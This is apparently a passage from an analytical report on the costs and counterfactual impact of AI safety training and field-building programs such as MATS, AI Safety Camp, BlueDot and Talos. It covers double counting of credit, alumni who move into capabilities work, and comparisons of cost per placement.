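| The researchers and all 40 staff | 280 | 2.8 |
| The researchers and the 20 staff who would otherwise have worked outside AI safety | 200 | 2.0 |
| The researchers and a quarter of the work of those 20 staff | 140 | 1.4 |

In the second row, one participant in 100 produces 57% of the program's total. If that person had attended a different program, this one's average would be less than half as high, even though its teaching would be the same. A funder who looks at the average should therefore ask how many similar programs had no such participant.

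The last row is closer to a fair share for the program, because an organisation like Apollo has many causes. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Hobbhahn also credits people who encouraged him early on, personal grants that removed his worries about money, his MATS mentor Evan Hubinger, and the donors who supplied Apollo's starting capital. He had attended AI Safety Camp too. Each of these may have been necessary, but giving each of them full credit for Apollo would count the organisation several times.

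Apollo's starting capital also came from more than one donor. According to Manifund, its grants of $335,000 to Apollo followed about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If some of Apollo's staff are MATS alumni, a program that counts them both as placements and as Apollo employees double-counts them.

### Timaeus and the $160 million grant

Timaeus, the research group led by MATS alumnus Jesse Hoogland, is a more extreme case. It started in August 2023 as a six-month project with $143,000 granted through Manifund, which gives individuals budgets to make grants. Kidd was one of the four people who approved the funding. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, now called Resolution, which has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

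Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early grants like investments in a startup. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023. Manifund attributes 20% of the Resolution grant, or $32 million, to Timaeus, which is 53 times the 2023 amount. At that multiple, the original $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting program had given out in total.

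The grant is real, but the return depends on generous assumptions. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the research needs. Counting only the firm amount cuts the return to 36 times and the value of the first grant to about $5.15 million, slightly less than the regranting total. Manifund also ignores dilution, which shrinks early investors' shares as later ones buy in. If each of three later funding rounds had sold 20% of a company, the early investors' return would have fallen by almost half.

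Treating the grant as a return is questionable, because a grant is money that an organisation has yet to spend, while a startup's valuation is an estimate of what the company will earn. A larger computing bill would raise Manifund's figure without improving the research. Resolution, which launched as Sequent, hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A 20% share of that is 8 to 16 people, some of whom would surely have worked on AI safety anyway.

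The 20% is also a guess. The rest of the founding team comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, including its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, so Coefficient Giving might have backed him without Timaeus. Hoogland's account suggests that his early supporters mainly saved him time. He told Manifund that its grant let the group start months earlier, and he thinks MATS brought the research agenda forward by more than a year. Bringing work forward by a year or so is valuable, but much less so than creating an organisation that would not otherwise exist.

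### Founders who make things worse

Venture investors can afford many failures because they can't lose more than they put in, and one success can pay for the rest. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that this reasoning doesn't apply to AI safety, where a bad organisation can do harm far beyond the money it spent. Kidd thought that most new organisations would find it hard to do significant harm, because so much effort in the wider economy already goes into making AI more capable.

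Habryka expected that encouraging young people to found safety organisations would usually produce companies that sell training exercises for AI models to large developers. He thought these exercises might have some connection to safety but would probably make things worse overall. Kidd knew of two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote it. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become lucrative and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two.

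Nanda took a position between them. He wanted more good founders but generally recommends founding an AI safety organisation only to people with experience in the field. He thought it was very hard because founders have to make difficult judgments without a mentor and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. He struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Another commenter asked whether Apollo was a counterexample, and the only person anyone named as a possible experienced co-founder there was a chief operating officer whose experience seemed to lie outside AI safety.

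### Growth that lowers quality

A program's multiplier can also be small if the people it adds do less useful work. A commenter called Jeremy wrote that multiplier effects are easy to overestimate because recruits tend to drift from important problems to easier ones. He thought MATS had made this mistake by dropping mentors who worked on what he considered the real technical problems. Kidd said Jeremy was referring to two mentors, and that a committee including experts in their field had informed the decision to drop them. Jeremy still called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered, so he was objecting to its choice of research, not how well it trains people.

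The dispute resembles the one over relevance in the Center for AI Safety's models. Someone who thinks only a tenth of current research matters should divide the multiplier by ten if recruits choose topics in the same proportions as existing researchers, and by more if recruits favour easy topics.

Habryka thought the median fellow had become weaker over the last few cohorts, and that about half of the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd disputed both claims and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all risen. Habryka answered that mentors increasingly want machine-learning skill, so their ratings could rise while fellows' understanding of the risks declines. Kidd largely agreed with that description but considered it a strength of the program.

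A fellow who had attended two cohorts about two years apart said the earlier one had more people who impressed them, but also more who were very incompetent. The fellow said some people in the later cohort seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it.

In response to worries about dilution, Kidd argues that selective programs and grantmakers can keep their standards high as more people arrive. He expects the field would achieve more in total even if average quality fell. Habryka objected that rejected applicants stay around and learn to imitate whatever evaluators look for, which makes good candidates harder to recognise, and that some push for lower standards.

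The time existing researchers spend on newcomers could cancel a program's gains. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and a program adds 100 who are half as productive, for a gain equal to 50 researchers. If screening, reviewing and dealing with the newcomers takes up 5% of everyone else's time, the field loses the same amount. Nobody has measured the real percentage. Kidd said he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower standards at MATS.

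### What happened at the AIRCS workshops

The most striking evidence for a negative multiplier came from a commenter who had helped recruit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. They did this between 2018 and 2020 at AIRCS, a series of workshops for computer scientists, and chose the work largely because they hoped for the kind of multiplier Kidd describes.

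Their most obvious effect was on a participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety but decided during their conversations to work on it. A few months later, contrary to the recruiter's intention, this person left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful) at OpenAI, and was still there when the commenter wrote.

The recruiter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm, and we can't tell from one case how often this happens. But the case shows how an evaluator using a survey could mistake harm for success. An evaluator who surveyed the participant at the end of the workshop would have recorded a counterfactual recruit to AI safety, and would have found the mistake only by checking the person's job later.

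The recruiter argued that a few conversations can change someone's career, but that in so little time the recruiter learns little about the person and gains no control over what they do next. The people who are easiest to persuade may also be the most confused about strategy. Kidd said he shares this fear. He noted that people in AI safety didn't yet see OpenAI as a place to avoid when the workshops took place, and they may come to see some of the companies that now hire MATS alumni as places to avoid too.

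### How many alumni work on capabilities

MATS has long acknowledged that field-building programs may end up advancing capabilities, and it called this a real and important concern in its response to critics of "mass movement building". Its published figures on alumni differ considerably.

In the 2024 alumni analysis, 78% of respondents were working on alignment and 1.4% on capabilities, a ratio of 56 to 1. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gave a ratio of only 8 to 1, using data that followed alumni's careers over time. The commenter was probably Kidd, since they wrote of "our alumni" at MATS. If 80% of alumni work in safety, 8 to 1 implies that 10% work on capabilities. Elsewhere, Kidd put the share working on capabilities at leading AI companies at about 2%. These figures can all be right if most of the 10% work at other companies.

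The 2024 survey's low response rate may also explain part of the gap. If 10% of all alumni were already working on capabilities at the time, about 17% of non-respondents must have been, which seems possible. Some alumni may have changed jobs after the survey.

Kidd estimates that another 22% of alumni do safety work at for-profit companies. He thinks this work is useful on the whole, but understands why others might think it mostly helps the companies look responsible. The next table shows how the ratio changes if all of these alumni count as capabilities researchers.

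| Source or assumption | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 alumni survey | 78% | 1.4% | 56 to 1 |
| Career data, with 80% in safety | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 |
| Career data, with safety staff at for-profit companies counted as capabilities | 58% | 32% | 1.8 to 1 |

The comment, probably by Kidd, also proposed a break-even ratio, at which the harm from new capabilities researchers would cancel the benefit from new safety researchers. It gave 1 safety researcher to 100 capabilities researchers as a best guess, and 1 to 10 as a reasonable alternative. MATS's ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is well above both, even in the table's last row.

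Such ratios depend on the argument, also made in the discussion of Kairos, that safety gains more from each new person because it is the smaller field. But people who join capabilities research still speed it up, which leaves less time to solve the safety problems. One commenter objected that the two groups overlap, because some safety research also speeds up capabilities by making AI systems reliable enough to sell.

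With eight MATS alumni in safety for every one in capabilities, the program's overall effect is negative only if each capabilities researcher undoes the work of more than eight safety researchers. The threshold falls to four if half of the safety alumni would have entered the field anyway but every move into capabilities happened because of the program. Most capabilities researchers probably do less harm than that, since the companies could hire someone else. Leakage is therefore more likely to reduce MATS's multiplier somewhat than to make it negative.

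An exceptional person could change this conclusion, just as one founder can account for most of a program's success. A commenter on Bergal's essay argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk. If those efforts are to blame for the companies, the commenter wrote, field-building has probably done far more harm than good so far.

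Habryka found it plausible, but not obvious, that the total was negative. He replied that anyone who counts the costs that broadly must count the benefits just as broadly, including a long public record of concern about AI that people now draw on when deciding what to do. Someone who appears to be Bergal largely agreed with him. They doubted that the world would have gained much time without this movement, and thought it would have been less prepared for the risks. They also expected new programs to accelerate AI much less than past ones did, if at all, because AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere.

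If MATS deserves credit for Apollo because Apollo's founder once attended the programme, then by the same standard earlier field-builders deserve blame for a capabilities company whose founders they influenced. If such companies would have appeared anyway, some of the successes credited to field-building might have too.

Habryka thought it was more useful to distinguish between kinds of field-building than to give an overall total, because he expected some kinds to be very good and others very bad. His rough test was whether a program sends people to places where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately, or to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves. A program could start applying this test by publishing a list of its alumni's employers and roles, updated every year.

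## How the figures compare across programs

Few programs publish enough for an outsider to check what they achieve. In 2026, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of them audited 17 programs, including MATS, AI Safety Camp, BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR. Only one gave a fully loaded cost per outcome. Two gave the response rate of the survey behind their results, and two published caveats about method beside their headline figure. None had chosen its outcome measures before a cohort began or published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. ML4Good, which was not among the 17, released an assessment in response, but it has no comparison group either.

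The auditor thought the programs with the most money shared the least detail. AI Safety Camp has a small budget and published an outside assessment in full, while BlueDot has raised $35 million and doesn't explain its 25% figure. Kidd replied that the camp probably commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had little reason to do the same. If he is right, funders could change this by requiring an assessment for large grants.

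The lack of comparison groups is the most serious gap, because without them every counterfactual share is either a guess or the opinion of participants. The auditor recommends comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff, where differences in score are mostly noise. When a senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers a second time, the average rating barely changed, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.4 points on a ten-point scale.

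Most cohorts are too small for such a study. By a standard calculation, the study would need about 150 people in each group to reliably detect a fall in the placement rate from 75% to 60%. LASR Labs admits 12 to 16 at a time, so programs would have to pool their data. The study would also miss the strongest participants, though the auditor argues they are the most likely to have found a job in the field anyway.

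### Coefficient Giving's unreleased evaluations

Some of the missing evidence may exist but be unpublished. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has conducted several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never shared them publicly. He expects it has done the same for its other large grantees.

Kidd thinks these investigations might be better than an independent analysis, because the funder employs most of the best evaluators of AI safety work. Nobody can directly observe a reduction in the risk of catastrophe, and the available substitutes, such as counts of papers and jobs, can mislead. For example, researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, has been good or bad for safety, and those counts would not show that disagreement.

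Others in the discussion replied that evaluation is a separate skill that few people in AI safety have trained in. They also said that grantmakers try to pick the best available grant, which is a different task from measuring a program's effect. GiveWell, for example, assesses grants to distribute a diarrhoea treatment but relies on specialists to measure the results. Kidd agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better. He said he would fund a "GiveWell for AI safety" himself if he didn't have a conflict of interest, but doubted that it could easily hire the right people.

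A private evaluation may be a sound basis for the funder's own decisions, but it can't replace a public one. Outsiders, including other donors, don't know which costs and outcomes it includes and can't check whether the evaluator followed up with rejected applicants. Independent evaluators can have conflicts of interest too, as Arb did when it assessed AI Safety Camp, but Arb disclosed them and published its inputs so that readers could recalculate the result.

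One commenter who has worked on this problem for Manifund asked Coefficient Giving to publish its rough calculations for grants above $10 million, which would include its two-year grant to MATS. Another worried that publication might distort the funder's decision-making. Coefficient Giving could avoid this by releasing only the costs, definitions and counts, without its opinions of people. It has said it is considering an internal project to set clearer standards for how career programs monitor their outcomes.

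### Talos, LASR Labs and programs with missing figures

Talos Network, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe, publishes a budget and an outcome count. Its fellows join an eight-week reading group and spend a week in Brussels, and the top fellows then get a paid six-month posting at a think tank, government body or international organisation. Talos says that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into roles that directly contribute to AI policy and safety.

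Talos expects to spend €2.5 million in 2026 and trains about 50 fellows a year, or about €50,000 per fellow. At a 70% placement rate, that is €71,000 (about $82,000) per placement. The true figure may be lower, because the budget also covers a new program for people with at least ten years' experience.

Talos also tells donors that €20,000 pays for one six-month posting, which it calls a placement, although the fellow does not yet have a permanent job. In an appeal a year earlier, Talos Network (2024) put the cost of an extra posting at $18,000. It gave its annual budget as about $2.9 million for 35 to 40 new fellows, or $73,000 to $83,000 each, which is at least four times the cost it quoted for an extra posting.

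One reader asked whether Talos fellows reduce the risk from AI more than the people employers would otherwise have hired. This matters more for the permanent job afterwards, which someone else would probably have filled, than for the posting, which a think tank may have created only because Talos was paying.

LASR Labs advertises that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but doesn't say how many alumni it has. The figure may include PhD students, since LASR mentions alumni doing safety research in PhD programs. AI Safety Camp's organisers leave PhD students out of their list of jobs. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010. If this paid for one cohort of 12 to 16 people and 90% of them found work, each placement cost £16,000 to £21,000. But stipends at the £11,000 advertised for summer 2026 would use more than half of the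 grant, so the full cost was probably higher. Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London* records a larger grant of £1,256,600, but this also pays for an office and student groups, and the funder doesn't give LASR's share.

ARENA has a known grant but no matching count of outcomes. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists a grant of £845,790 from January 2025. A cohort has about 30 people, so the grant comes to £28,000 per participant if it paid for one cohort and £9,400 if it paid for three.

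Fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program spend four months on safety research. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* reports that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and over 40% later joined Anthropic full time, but it gives neither a budget nor a cohort size, so the cost per placed researcher can't be calculated from these figures. The 40% omits fellows who joined other safety organisations and may include some who took jobs at Anthropic outside safety.

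### The estimates side by side

The table below lists the estimates for each program. Holton and Yagudin published the range for AI Safety Camp. The other costs per placement are calculations from published inputs and, for MATS in 2026, assumptions about how much fellows use.

| Program and year | Outcome counted | Costs included | Average or marginal | Counterfactual adjustment | Mentor time | Result |
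|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, 2024 | New researcher with a publication | Planned budgets | Average | Based on career histories | Excluded | $12,000–$30,000 |
| MATS, 2024 | Alumnus working in the field | One more fellow, without staff | Marginal | None | Excluded | $43,750 |
| MATS main program, 2026 | Alumnus working in the field | One more fellow, without staff | Marginal | None | Excluded | $80,000 |
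| MATS with extension, 2026 | Alumnus working in the field | As above, plus extension | Marginal | None | Excluded | $185,000 |
| Talos, 2026 | Role in AI policy or safety | Whole budget | Average | None | Excluded | €71,000 |
| BlueDot course, 2022 | Roughly full-time safety work | Course cost per student | Average | Subtracts people already in the field | – | £1,400 |
| ML4Good, 2026 | – | Bootcamp, mostly staff | Average | – | – | €1,500 per participant |
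| Kairos, 2026 | Full-time job at a core safety organisation | – | – | None | – | 80 placements |
| LASR Labs, 2026 | Work in safety or security, 90% | – | – | None | – | – |
| ARENA, 2025 | – | Grant of £845,790 | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic Fellows, first cohort | Job at Anthropic, over 40% | – | – | None | – | – |
| Horizon Fellowship | – | – | – | – | – | – |

*A dash marks a gap. Horizon is a US technology-policy fellowship. The Center for AI Safety's results are in research years, so they have no row.*

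In a follow-up of its 2022 course, BlueDot Impact found that 123 of the 342 students were later working roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18 when they enrolled. At £440 per student, the 105 additional people cost about £1,400 each. BlueDot also reported that 20 of the 105 had expressed no interest beforehand. If the course gets credit only for those 20, the cost rises to £7,500 each.

### AI Safety Camp and MATS on one basis

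The table suggests that a 2024 MATS placement cost 1.5 to 3.6 times as much as a new researcher from AI Safety Camp. This comparison is unfair to the camp because its figure covers only people it added to the field, while the MATS figure covers all participants who later worked in the field.

The comparison is fairer if both figures cover the same kinds of costs. The camp costs $3,000 per participant including stipends, and MATS costs about $45,000 including staff. Neither figure includes mentors' time or the MATS extension. The next table divides these costs by several measures of success.

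| What counts as a success | Camp rate | MATS rate | Camp cost | MATS cost | MATS cost as a multiple of the camp's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | 100% | 100% | $3,000 | $45,000 | 15 |
| Working in the field, according to alumni surveys | 71% | 78% | $4,200 | $58,000 | 14 |
| Having published research | 48% | 68% | $6,300 | $66,000 | 10 |
| New publication for the camp, job in the field for MATS | 21% | 80% | $14,400 | $56,000 | 4 |
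| Counterfactual placement | 8% | 40% (assumed) | $38,000 | $113,000 | 3 |

The second and third rows compare similar outcomes, and MATS costs 10 to 14 times as much per success in both. The ratio falls to four in the fourth row only because the camp's standard is stricter. Holton and Yagudin required a first publication, which the MATS standard does not.

Even the surveys don't measure exactly the same thing. The camp's 71% includes people who only have side projects in AI safety. One MATS survey respondent was a postdoctoral researcher on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time, and the camp might have counted them as a success.

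Jobs at AI companies are also hard to classify. One alumnus in the MATS report worked on Anthropic's pretraining team and described the job as capabilities work. A program that counted every job at an AI company as a placement would include that person.

The last row of the table depends on the assumption that half of the placed MATS fellows would have entered the field anyway. Arb's method for the camp excluded people with earlier research experience. MATS selects many such people, so the same method might give it a much lower rate. The ranges below allow for this uncertainty.

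| | AI Safety Camp | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants later placed | 17–48% | 60–80% |
| Cost per placement | $6,300–$17,600 | $56,000–$75,000 |
| Share of participants who are counterfactual placements | 4–15% | 12–64% |
| Cost per counterfactual placement | $20,000–$75,000 | $70,000–$375,000 |

The camp's 17% comes from its organisers' list of 43 jobs, and the 48% is the share of participants with any publication in AI or AI safety. The 4–15% range reflects sampling error in Arb's estimate. For MATS, the 60% figure allows for graduates who didn't answer surveys or haven't yet found jobs, and the counterfactual share of placements ranges from 20% to 80%.

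MATS costs 3 to 12 times as much per placement as the camp, so better data are unlikely to close that gap. Per counterfactual placement, MATS could cost anywhere from slightly less than the camp to 19 times as much. The two cost ranges barely overlap, and MATS is cheaper only if the camp's results are close to the worst the data allow and its own are close to the best the assumptions allow.

The largest gap between the programs' figures comes mostly from differences in what they count. A camp without stipends costs $600 per participant, while MATS costs $35,000, or 58 times as much. Including the camp's stipends and MATS's staff costs reduces the ratio to 15, and comparing the cost per counterfactual placement instead of per participant reduces it to three. That threefold difference is based on central estimates, and the true difference could be much larger or zero. Some of the extra money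 pays for full-time work, housing and experienced mentors, which may produce better researchers and bring them into the field sooner.

### Comparisons that hold

Costs per placement are comparable when programs take people at the same stage, count the same outcome and wait the same length of time before counting it. By this standard, the camp's closest match is BlueDot's course, as Gavin Leech of Arb also said in the discussion of Holton and Yagudin's assessment. He recalled that the 2018 camp accepted about 80% of applicants, compared with around 3% for MATS in 2023, though Kidd put the MATS rate at about 15%. BlueDot offered places to 76% of applicants in 2022.

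BlueDot's course and the camp were also both online, and their evaluators tried to identify people who were not already heading into the field. BlueDot's 20 students with no earlier interest cost about $9,400 each. The camp's cost per new researcher is about $7,600 without stipends and $38,000 with them. The $9,400 and $7,600 figures are too close to rank, since BlueDot's 20 had roughly full-time jobs while Arb required only one publication. Arb also allowed more time for some of its participants, and interest in AI surged soon after the BlueDot course. Still, comparing the camp with BlueDot is a better test of the camp's value than comparing it with MATS.

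LASR Labs and MATS both run for about three months, pay stipends and prepare people for technical safety jobs. If LASR published its cost per cohort and the number of alumni behind its 90% figure, a funder could compare the two with few adjustments.

The Talos figure of about $82,000 per placement is an average that includes staff and long paid postings, while the main MATS program's figure of about $80,000 is marginal and leaves staff out. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that the two programs cost about the same. The programs also train people for different jobs, so a funder who needs more policy staff in Brussels would gain little from a cheaper technical researcher in Berkeley.

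The follow-up period can change a rate even within one organisation. BlueDot's 25% claim covers the first six months, while 36% of its 2022 students were working on AI safety one to two years after the course. The definitions may differ, but the extra time probably raised the rate. A fair comparison would check every program's alumni at the same point, such as 18 months after they finish. MATS would have to specify whether its alumni finish at the end of the main program or of the extension.

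### Counting a camp graduate twice

In the discussion of Holton and Yagudin's assessment, one camp alumnus who went on to MATS said he had also taken BlueDot's course during the camp. Ellen replied that he would add the story to the camp's records. BlueDot and MATS could record it too, and all three programs would be right that the alumnus had attended and now worked in the field.

The error arises when a funder adds the records together. Suppose the camp trains 100 people at $3,000 each. Ten go on to MATS, at $45,000 each, and eight of those find jobs in the field.

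| How the funder counts | Spending | Placements | Cost per placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp alone | $300,000 | 8 | $37,500 |
| MATS alone | $450,000 | 8 | $56,250 |
| Both programs' reports added together | $750,000 | 16 | $46,875 |
| Whole path, each person counted once | $750,000 | 8 | $93,750 |

The last row gives the real cost of training these eight people, which is the sum of the two programs' separate costs. The figure in the third row is half as large because each person is counted twice. If four other camp graduates had found jobs without attending MATS, the same $750,000 would have produced 12 placements at $62,500 each. The funder should then apply the counterfactual share once, to the two programs combined. If half of the 12 would have entered the field without either program, the cost is $125,000 per counterfactual placement.

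Estimating each program's counterfactual impact separately does not prevent double counting. A hypothetical person has a 10% chance of entering the field with neither program, 20% with only the camp, 50% with only MATS and 80% with both. Removing the camp lowers the chance from 80% to 50%, so the camp can claim 30 percentage points. Removing MATS lowers it to 20%, so MATS can claim 60. Together they can claim 90 points, but they raised the person's chance by only 70, from 10% to 80%.

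Kidd mentioned the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides credit without this excess. It credits each program with its average contribution across every order in which the programs could be introduced. The camp adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it gets 20. MATS adds 40 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so it gets 50. The two shares add up to 70.

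As Kidd said, these values are hard to work out in practice. The calculation requires the person's chances under all four combinations, and nobody has measured even one of them reliably. The cost of the whole path is easier to calculate because it requires only a record of which programs each person attended and what each program spent. Chris Clay had compiled part of that record by January 2024, collecting more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships. He asked for help finding out how many of those people would have entered the field anyway, but nobody seems to have published an answer.
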